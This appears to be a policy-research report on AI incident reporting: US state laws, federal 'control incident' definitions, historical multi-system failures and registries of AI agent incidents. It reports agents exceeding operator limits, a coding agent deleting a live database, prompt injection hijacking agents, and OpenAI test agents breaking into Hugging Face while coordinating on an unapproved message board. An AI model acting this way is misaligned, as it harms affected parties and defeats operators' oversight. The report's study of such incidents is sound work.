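| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having facts that support a reasonable belief |
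| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| First aggregated report | 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

All three states keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, accept reports from the public, ask for the same four items and exempt the reports from public disclosure. From January 2027, one event involving two developers' models could lead to six reports, one from each developer to each state, with no shared reference number.

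All three laws let a developer comply more simply by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. New York requires developers who do this to send it copies of their federal incident reports. The other two states don't, so they could have fewer reports to compare.

Two provisions in New York's act bear on interaction failures. The first preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. Two developers could each use it to blame the other, although the record would then at least show that a second system was involved. The second provision lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. New York could therefore ask developers which other systems were involved without passing another law.

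From 2028, Illinois will also require large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit covers the developer's published safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor might notice that a developer never checks whether other companies' systems were involved when something goes wrong. But the audit examines one developer's procedures rather than investigating a particular incident, and it doesn't give the auditor access to another developer's logs.

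### The federal definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued joint guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The title follows a recent executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, tells agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The ten practices are meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies ask these organisations to voluntarily share information on incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

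National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the new definitions. A control incident happens when "one or more SI agents" take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set to define the task or ensure human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

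The definition therefore covers several agents but refers to a single operator. It easily covers a case where one company's agents jointly exceed their task. If agents from two companies interact, each company has to check its own agents against its own limits, and the definition has no separate category for the interaction.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. The agencies treat an agent as instructed if it obeyed a prompt injection, a command an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads. This makes some interactions hard to classify. Suppose a buyer's agent overspends its limit because of a message from a supplier's agent. If the supplier's agent was only bargaining, the overspending was uninstructed and may be a control incident. If the supplier designed the message to hijack the buyer's agent, the overspending was instructed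 and is not a control incident. The buyer's logs would contain the same message in both cases, so the buyer might need the supplier's records to tell which case occurred.

The library's loss would not be a control incident, since all three programs stayed within the limits their owners had set.

TechRadar's article criticises the guidance for neglecting the organisations that agents harm. It counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which affected an outside party, such as Hugging Face. None of these outside parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so they are not the guidance's main audience. Yet they often hold part of the evidence, because the developer has the record of what its agent did, but the affected company has the logs of the accounts and systems the agent used. The author's company sells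 security services, so the recommendations should be treated with caution, but the point about logs is sound.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, another opinion piece, argues that a developer, an evaluator, a cloud provider and a user who share a system need comparable accounts of what an agent did and which limit it crossed. NIST guidance may partly meet this need. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general incident-response guidance and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Participants in the NIST workshop behind the plan asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence.

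### Whether states should be able to investigate

SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a developer's logs or send in investigators, so the office has to rely on a short statement and any later amendment. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation and might obtain documents through the lawsuit. Violations include failing to report, making misleading statements and breaking the company's own safety framework. If both developers had properly reported an interaction failure, the failure itself would give the attorney general no grounds to sue under the act. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no penalty for ignoring it.

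*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the act. These sources could expose a developer that hid a serious accident, but they are much less likely to reveal an interaction failure, because a whistleblower usually knows only what happened inside their own company. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers to the attorney general only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

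There is a reasonable case for starting with narrow duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to begin with structured transparency and gather evidence for later regulation without halting AI development. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A narrow duty makes it clear who must report, since a company knows whether it has trained a frontier model. If everyone whose system contributed to an incident had to report it, many would not know that the duty applied to them. A brief warning is also more useful to an official who has to act quickly than a full analysis that arrives months later.

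This is a good argument for a short first report, but not for ending the process there. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first and then requires it to investigate. A US state could likewise keep its deadline and its rules on who must report, and add a power to ask for logs when a first report mentions another company's system. New York's office could probably require a follow-up report under its existing powers. It would be harder to require reports from companies that only run agents built on someone else's model, because the act's reporting duty applies to developers.

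## Three interaction failures that investigators reconstructed

California's emergency office has no power to demand logs from the companies involved in an AI incident. Financial regulators and air-accident investigators can often obtain such records, and have used them to explain how systems with different owners combined to cause harm. Two well-documented examples are the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 and the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The collision did not involve AI, but its investigators had unusually complete records from all sides. Economists have also used price data from German petrol stations to study what happens when competitors let software set their prices.

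### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated. Their staffs released preliminary findings after twelve days and a full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The official copy is the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on the blog Can Turtles Fly, reprints the executive summary and parts of a New York Times article that names two of the companies involved.

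Traders were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. Much of the trouble began in the market for E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m. the value of standing offers to buy them had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. The joint report then gives this sequence:

1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares it held. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.
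2. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and seldom hold much, probably bought the first batches. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000.
3. Trading volume rose, so the fund company's program sold faster. E-Minis lost about 3 per cent in four minutes.
4. Other firms bought the cheap E-Minis and sold matching amounts of shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.
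5. High-frequency traders began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 net. The price fell another 1.7 per cent.
6. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover.

The program's rule was about as simple as profnath's in the book-price example. It was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. This works well when high volume means that many people want to buy. But if two firms pass the same 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, volume rises by 10,000 contracts and the program's target rises by 900, although nobody new has bought anything. The fund company had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that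 also factored in price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

A separate crisis then began in individual shares. Many trading firms' systems stop automatically when prices move too far, so that staff can check whether the data are wrong. At about 2:45 p.m. many of these systems paused at once, as intended, which removed many of the buyers. Some firms returned cautiously and others withdrew from the market. Orders to sell at any price then met placeholder quotes that firms had entered only because a rule required them to always quote a price. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

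An engineer who checked one firm's automatic pause would have considered it a sensible precaution. The pauses became harmful because so many firms had them and the same fall in prices triggered them. The exchange's five-second pause, by contrast, stopped all trading in the E-Mini market at once, so no firm had to trade while the others were absent.

The joint report's summary describes no malfunction in any of the trading programs. Selling without regard to price was arguably a design fault, like the missing price ceiling in the book-price example. But one of the report's lessons is that "the interaction between automated execution programs and algorithmic trading strategies" can quickly drive buyers and sellers out of a market.

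Officials told the New York Times that the seller was Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas. Barclays Capital had supplied the program, but Waddell & Reed chose its settings. The other systems belonged to high-frequency traders, to firms that traded between the two markets, and to market makers, which normally stand ready to buy and sell.

No single firm's records could have revealed the circular trading. The investigators could find it because the exchange's audit trail identifies the account behind each trade and puts the trades in order. They also interviewed trading firms to learn why their systems had paused. The SEC's copy of the report cites a section of the Commodity Exchange Act to explain why it includes information about individual traders' positions. Even with these powers, the work was slow because collecting data from so many firms and exchanges was neither standardised nor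 fully automated, as the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) acknowledges.

### Disputes over who caused it

Waddell & Reed denied that its sale had disrupted the market. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company said it believed it was one of 250 firms trading E-Minis during the sell-off and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. It added that the price had risen during its trade. That last point is weak, because the program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., several minutes after the recovery began. The program could have helped cause the fall and still been running when the price rose.

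The Chicago Mercantile Exchange also argued that the sale was too small, or too common, to explain such an extreme event, according to an article filed in the AI Incident Database. This is a good objection to blaming Waddell & Reed alone, but it fits an interaction failure quite well. If similar sales usually cause no trouble, the explanation must include what was different about the market that day and how other firms' programs reacted. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, likewise concludes from the joint report that "there was no one culprit".

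In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the market by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. US regulators had never alleged that manipulation played a role in the crash until then, Fortune (2015) notes. Former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest and two professors at the University of California, Santa Cruz, then examined trading on the day of the crash by the millisecond. They concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, Fortune (2016) reports.

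Another article in the AI Incident Database explains this using the but-for test, saying that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao. It adds that the study does not clear Sarao of manipulation and mostly supports the joint report on the cause of the crash. More than five years later, specialists with access to very detailed records were still arguing about one participant's role, so a database editor with a few news stories has little chance of settling such a question.

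Vecellio's *High Frequency Trading, Accident Investigation, and the 6 May 2010 Stock Market* applied Leveson's accident model, STAMP, to the crash. This is some evidence that the method can be used on systems with more than one owner, though regulators had already investigated this crash.

### How the AIID records the crash

The AIID includes the crash as Incident 28, but the record attributes it to one program. On the database's *Navinder Sarao* page, the description reads "A modified algorithm was able to cause dramatic price volatility". The page dates the crash to 8 May, two days after it happened, and counts 30 supporting reports. It lists Sarao, Waddell & Reed and Barclays Capital each as both developer and deployer.

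The joint report does not name the seller, but an editor who combined it with the New York Times article could have used the existing fields to list Barclays Capital as a developer, Waddell & Reed as a deployer, and the high-frequency traders and market makers as deployers of other systems.

The taxonomies also point to a single program. A preview copy of the record, AI Incident Database's *Incident 28*, shows these entries:

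| Taxonomy | Entry |
|---|---|
| GMF, known goal | Automatic Stock Trading |
| GMF, potential failures | Overfitting; Gaming Vulnerability |
| CSETv0, full description | The blame fell on a single trader, Sarao |
| CSETv0, technology purveyor | Sarao |

Overfitting means that a program has learned the details of its past data too closely and does badly on new data. A gaming vulnerability means that other people can exploit the program. The second label fits if Sarao's fake orders misled other firms' programs, but neither label covers a selling program that speeds up because other programs are trading more.

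One of the reports in the preview copy opens with the first sentence of the joint report's summary, so the official account was in the file, and a lack of information does not explain these entries. But about half of the reports date from 2015, when Sarao's arrest was in the news, and the CSETv0 entry mentions the criminal charges. The annotators seem to have followed the most recent and most frequent explanation, which was also the easiest to express as one person misusing one system.

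The Japanese version of the record, AI Incident Database's *インシデント 28*, also lists CSETv1 and the MIT categories. The answer to CSETv1's question about whether the AI was interacting with another AI should be "yes" for this incident.

The OECD's monitor is even less suited to recording the crash, because it adds articles to an event for only four days and the joint report took nearly five months to appear.

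### German petrol stations

The harm at German petrol stations was much harder to notice than a market crash. Software that sets fuel prices automatically became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied whether it changed stations' margins, the retail price of fuel minus its wholesale cost.

Since 2013, German law has required petrol stations to report price changes to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office, so the prices of competing stations are available in one place. Assad and colleagues used this data, which they describe as comprehensive and high-frequency. But stations did not have to report what software they used, and nobody had published a list of adopters.

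The researchers therefore inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. They looked for structural breaks, or sudden and lasting changes, in several measures of pricing that the software should affect. For example, a station might go from changing its price a few times a day to changing it far more often. A single break could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if it had breaks in more than one measure within about four weeks. Roughly 30 per cent of stations met this condition, and most of the breaks occurred in mid-2017, as the software was spreading.

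A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could still mislead, because stations may have bought the software when they expected local competition to weaken, and their margins would then have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, a variable that makes a station's adoption more likely but should not affect its margin in any other way. If a head office introduces software across its network, a particular station may get it for reasons unrelated to local competition. The method fails if head offices timed the introduction because they expected higher margins across their networks.

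Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. The 2020 version of the study, by Assad, Clark and colleagues, also gives figures for areas with exactly two stations:

| Local market | Which stations adopted | Change in margins |
|---|---|---|
| One station | That station | No increase |
| Two stations | One | No change |
| Two stations | Both | 28 per cent higher |

Margins rose only where both of two competing stations used the software, which is the main evidence for an interaction. If the software raised margins simply by predicting demand better, stations with no competitors should have benefited too, as should stations whose only competitor had not adopted it. On average, then, each station's adoption passes the but-for test, because the increase disappears without it.

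No station's software needs to have malfunctioned. To an owner, a program that raises margins is working properly. Drivers bear the loss, but each loses very little. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent increase would add about 2.2 cents, or €1.10 for a 50-litre tank. Few drivers would notice, and none could tell from a receipt that two programs were involved.

The study cannot show what anybody intended. At least three explanations fit the price data:

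- The programs learned by themselves that undercutting a competitor only leads to lower prices for both.
- The owners chose settings that made their programs follow each other's prices, perhaps knowing what would happen.
- Both stations bought software from one supplier, which coordinated their prices.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the last possibility, in which a shared supplier is the hub and the stations are the spokes. To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need the programs' settings, the supplier's contracts and probably the companies' emails. In their summary, Clark and Ershov write only that adoption "may have softened competition". Fernández Ashman and colleagues, who use the case to criticise the EU's guidance, go further and state that prices rose without any explicit coordination. That may well be true, but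 price data alone cannot rule out an agreement.

The case would also be difficult to enter in the AIID. Under its guide, editors should file a purely statistical pattern as an issue rather than an incident, and this study does not identify a particular sale or victim. Incident 1559, on Californian petrol stations, is easier to record because it concerns an allegation about a specific product. The OECD's definition of an incident fits the case better because it includes a "series of events".

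### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger aircraft and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* identifies them as Bashkirian Airlines Flight 2937, a Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and DHL Flight 611, a Boeing flying from Bergamo to Brussels. A Swiss company was controlling both flights from Zurich, although they were over Germany.

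Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision warning system that works independently of controllers on the ground. It first alerts pilots to nearby traffic, then, if a collision seems likely, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. No AI was involved, but the case is relevant because TCAS and a human controller gave instructions that were each meant to prevent a collision but together led to one.

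*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air-accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision to the nearest second. Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb, just as the Tupolev starts to descend |
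| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's co-pilot said that the crew had a TCAS instruction to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The co-pilot questioned the descent twice, but nobody in the cockpit mentioned that TCAS should take priority or that the other aircraft had probably received the opposite instruction.

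The BFU found no technical defects in either aircraft and no evidence that TCAS had malfunctioned. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS's first instructions. The controller's instruction might also have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below the Boeing's original altitude when they collided. The Boeing's crew, whose reaction the BFU considered correct, had descended into the Tupolev's path.

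As in the book-price example, nothing malfunctioned, but the design could have been improved. Engineers had developed a change to TCAS before the accident. According to Eurocontrol's analysis, the modified version would have reversed its instructions during the encounter, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed.

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed too late that the aircraft were getting too close, and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller even after TCAS told them to climb. It also listed systemic causes, which concern the organisations and rules behind the events:

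- **Rules for TCAS:** aviation authorities had not integrated the system properly. International rules, national rules and companies' instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual, for example, gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions.
- **Staffing in Zurich:** managers did not ensure that controllers staffed all open workstations at night, and for years had tolerated one controller working while the other rested.

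There were also many ordinary failures. Maintenance in Zurich had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines, and the backup telephone system had a defect. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through. An audible warning sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody noticed it. An analyst with a fixed list of defects could have filled several entries under "cause" without mentioning the contradictory instructions. The BFU could include them because its report format allowed it to describe systemic causes in its own words.

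The investigators had flight data and cockpit voice recordings from both aircraft, and Zurich's radio recordings and radar data. The impact destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the Tupolev's contained essential data about both aircraft. Russian specialists helped to transcribe the Tupolev's voice recording, and a Boeing 757 captain on Bahrain's team helped with the Boeing's. Bahrain, Russia, Switzerland and the United States all took part under international aviation rules. German law limited the investigation's purpose to preventing future accidents and excluded assigning blame, which may have made it easier for the parties to cooperate.

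The BFU recommended changes to how the systems worked together. In October 2002, long before it finished its report, it recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so is too dangerous. It later recommended that TCAS automatically transmit its instructions to controllers. The controller in Zurich had depended on a radio message from the Boeing's crew, which came 23 seconds after TCAS issued their instruction to descend.

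### Why records from several owners were necessary

Each party's own records would have supported a different and incomplete explanation.

| Records | Likely conclusion from those records alone |
|---|---|
| Waddell & Reed's orders | The program followed its settings in a falling market |
| A high-frequency trader's orders | The firm kept its holdings small, as usual |
| One petrol station's accounts | Profits rose after the station bought new software |
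| The Boeing's recorders | The crew followed TCAS and the other aircraft still hit them |
| The Tupolev's recorders | The crew followed the controller instead of TCAS |

Most of these conclusions are true, and a company could report any of them in good faith. An investigator would have to combine the records to see that one system's output had changed what another did, or that margins rose only when both stations adopted the software. This strongly suggests that some interaction failures go unrecorded, whatever fields a database has, because nobody holds enough of the evidence.

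The argument is stronger for harms that are hard to detect. The collapse in share prices and the crash of the two aircraft were immediately obvious, and investigators needed the pooled records only to find out why they happened. But the overcharging at the petrol stations could not be detected without data from many competitors. If AI systems cause similar small overcharges in markets without a public price register, neither the victims nor the companies are likely to report them.

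Collecting the evidence also doesn't always require legal powers. Eisen worked out the book-price spiral from a public web page. The German price register is similar, because stations report all the time, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and a researcher can look for patterns years later. The CFTC, the SEC and the BFU began collecting most of their evidence only after an obvious disaster. That approach is practical for a stock market crash, but no authority would spend five months investigating a library's loss of $976.

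These cases cannot show how common interaction failures are, since investigators could reconstruct them in such detail only because records existed and somebody had access to them. Even pooled records have gaps if nobody recorded the relevant information. Economists had to guess which petrol stations used pricing software. The BFU found that it needed better evidence from the control room, and recommended that control centres record background conversation and noise at controllers' workstations, as aircraft already do in the cockpit.

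## Registers of AI agent incidents, and what they hold on agents that interact

The trading programs of 2010 could affect each other only through prices and volumes. AI agents can also exchange messages, share files and copy each other's methods, so the several collections of agent incidents that appeared in 2026 should be a good place to look for interaction failures. But in the best-documented cases of agents acting together, one company owned all the agents. Public records of interactions between agents with different owners mostly describe either bad behaviour in general terms or an ordinary security flaw in the platform.

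### The Agent Incident Registry

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives each incident a permanent number that anyone can cite, as the CVE list does for software vulnerabilities. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Agent Incident Registry* how they searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record needs a source that the curators retrieved and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. The curators quarantine another 52 leads that lack this support and exclude them from the statistics.

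The registry counts disclosed events, not articles, victims or downloads. Several reports of one event become one record, and so does a malicious campaign that spreads through many software packages. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question about harm. By the same logic, if two companies' agents together harmed someone, the event would get one record. That is an advantage over the US state laws, under which the two developers would each report the event separately.

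Every record has exactly one of four causal roles.

| Causal role | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 |
| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 |
| A person acted on the system's output | 36 | 31 |
| Somebody only drew a response out of the system | 2 | 0 |

These roles suit incidents with one agent. Suppose a supplier's agent sends a false invoice and a buyer's agent pays it. The buyer's agent is both the target and the agent that acted, so a curator has to choose between the two roles. The payment also resembles the third role, in which somebody relies on a system's wrong output, but the registry reserves that role for people. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are difficult and mark 113 of the 487 roles as debatable.

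Realised harm means that a real party suffered a real consequence. When a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, the harm was realised. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. That counts only as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer. The distinction largely follows how an event became public:

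| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Observed attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38 per cent of the records involve realised harm. That figure mainly reflects how often researchers and vendors published vulnerabilities, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent will harm someone.

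The distinction is especially useful for interactions between agents, because some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, file systems and lasting memories. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and some agents obeyed people who were not their owners. Under the registry's rules, the study would normally count as a research demonstration, which shows that such failures can happen but not that they have happened to anyone outside a laboratory.

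### The labels for interaction

The registry has a field for the part of a system involved in an incident, with twelve possible values, and one of them is "multi-agent system". It also maps records to a list of ten risks for AI agents from OWASP, an organisation best known for its lists of security risks in web software. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP's 2025 review of agent security listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition ties real vulnerabilities and breaches to nearly every category. Two of the ten concern relations between agents. Kumar and colleagues apply them as follows:

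- **Insecure Inter-Agent Communication:** a message on its way from one agent to another is injected, faked, replayed, intercepted or altered.
- **Cascading Failures:** a fault spreads beyond its origin across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet.

Neither covers every interaction failure, because the first requires interference with a message and the second requires a fault. The book-price example involved no interference and no fault, since each seller's program read the other's real price and did what its owner had set it to do.

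The example is also outside the registry's scope, which covers generative AI and physical systems such as driverless cars, but not a program that multiplies a price by 0.9983. If both sellers had instead used language-model agents with the same pricing rules, the library's loss would qualify, as a safety failure with realised harm in which the agent acted. Every record within OWASP's scope gets at least one of the ten codes, so a curator would have to pick something. The closest is probably "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", which covers an agent that uses a permitted tool unsafely, but it describes one agent's behaviour. A curator could also treat the missing price ceiling as a fault and choose "Cascading Failures". That would at least make the case easier to find, but the price rise did not begin with a fault in one program that spread to the other.

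A count of the records under either code would be hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues assign 964 codes to 451 records, an average of 2.14 each, and automatic rules alone assigned the codes for 175 of those records. They warn against using the totals to estimate how common a mechanism is. Cross-owner failures pose a more basic problem because the fields the paper describes include an agent's vendor and the target, but not the owner of each agent. A fleet that one bank runs and a group of agents from ten banks could both carry the label "multi-agent system", and somebody would have to read the records one by one to separate them.

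Curators can also apply the same codes very differently. AgentRisk (2026), a register of 18 incidents, applies the code for insecure communication between agents to an incident in which a payment agent sent $250,000 instead of $4, although its description of the incident mentions no second agent. It does not apply that code to a flaw at Moltbook, a social network for agents, even though the flaw supposedly let outsiders inject instructions through a channel built for messages between agents. The Moltbook entry cites no report of the event, so it is weak evidence about Moltbook, but it is still quite good evidence that people misapply the codes.

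Tests of agents add little information about failures between interacting agents. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests. By their count, the tests cover only three of the twelve parts of a system, and multi-agent systems are not among the three. Every test involves an attacker's instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, so an interaction failure without an attacker would not appear in the results.

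### The Agent Incident Ledger and other vendors' lists

The Agent Incident Ledger, a smaller collection from the cybersecurity firm Manifold Security, records how much each company disclosed. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, it held 59 publicly reported incidents on 30 October 2026. In each, agents took harmful actions that their operator had not intended. The incidents range from escapes from test environments to compromised software supply chains.

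The disclosures leave out much of what an investigator would need. Only 24 per cent (about 14 of the 59) fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. Companies withheld at least part of 92 per cent of the "core details", such as system prompts and reasoning settings. The median delay between the first harmful action and the disclosure was 70 days.

These gaps matter more when an incident involves systems owned by two companies, because an investigator needs the details from both. If each company fully explained its side 24 per cent of the time, and the two decided independently, both explanations would be available in only about 6 per cent of cases. Real companies would not decide independently, since one company's disclosure might push the other to disclose too, or make its lawyers more cautious. Even so, full explanations from both companies are bound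 to be less common than a full explanation from one.

The ledger's definition also depends on what an operator intended. This works well for an agent that runs out of control, but less well when two owners each intended everything their own agent did and only the combined result was unwelcome.

A third company's list shows how much totals depend on what compilers choose to include. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) describes the Orca AI Incident Archive, which FlashLabs released in September 2026 with 354 entries. Of these, 85 are research, 70 are policy developments, and only 127 involve confirmed damage. Mynavi News names nine of the archive's twelve entry types, and none of the nine is for interaction between agents.

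The registry and the ledger both come from firms that sell security for agents. Kumar and colleagues disclose this as a conflict of interest that could affect what they collect and how they label it. A security vendor has more reason to look for attacks that its products might block than for two well-behaved agents that drove up a price with no intruder involved. The registry also includes 92 safety failures, so its curators do not look only for attackers, but they can collect only what others have published.

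### A taxonomy that keeps only failures involving people

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who do not sell agent security, took a different route through the general repositories. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, started with 3,754 records from the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository and wanted to know how agents fail the people who use or encounter them. They retrieved candidates by the names of 98 agent products, by an "agentic" tag, and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates they had 950, which they checked against the original news reports. They kept 695 and excluded the rest for these reasons:

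- 135 did not involve a deployed agent;
- 52 involved no actual failure or harm;
- 68 involved a failure that did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

They derived twelve categories of failure from the 695, including "boundary violation", in which an agent does more than its user asked, and "no timely intervention", in which a person sees the problem too late to stop it.

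Few of the exclusions can be failures between agents. Even if all 68 records in the last group were such failures, they would make up only 7 per cent of the 950. The true figure is probably much lower, because the examples given for this group are corporate data practices and disputes over training data. The filter on actual harm could also remove interaction failures. It would exclude the book-price episode of 2011, for example, because nobody bought the book.

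The bigger effect may be on the records that stay in. Wang and colleagues define failures broadly enough to include harm to people who never used the agent. In one of their cases, an agent exploring a booking service removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the place. An incident in which two agents together harm a person can therefore pass the filter, but the coder will classify it by what the person could see, stop or undo. If an AI agent had done the library's purchasing, the loss might be classified as "failure goes undetected", because no librarian noticed the price before the order went through. That classification is accurate and useful to whoever designs the library's software, but it leaves out the two sellers.

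Wang and colleagues also checked how many qualifying records their search had missed. They drew a random sample of 280 from the 2,775 records it had not retrieved and found 23 that qualified, which suggests that roughly 230 are missing from their set of 695. All 23 fitted the existing twelve kinds, so they conclude that the taxonomy needs no more. This is reasonable evidence for failures involving people, but it cannot show whether failures between agents need their own category, because the check used the same exclusion criteria as the original screening.

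They were not obliged to study interactions between agents, and other work does. They cite MAST, a taxonomy of coordination failures among language-model agents. MAST relies on execution traces, the step-by-step logs of what each agent did, so anyone using it needs the logs of every agent. Public incident reports very rarely include these logs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested and were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved shared message board. The Agent Incident Registry's rules would probably count all of this as a single record, with the same weight as one agent deleting one database.

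Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, connected several warning signs. Hugging Face then analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions and worked out the order of events, but it did not know which model had powered the agents. Willison dates OpenAI's discovery of the attack to 19 July, and OpenAI publicly attributed the attack to its own models two days later. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI says that each company's security team detected the activity on its own side before the two made contact.

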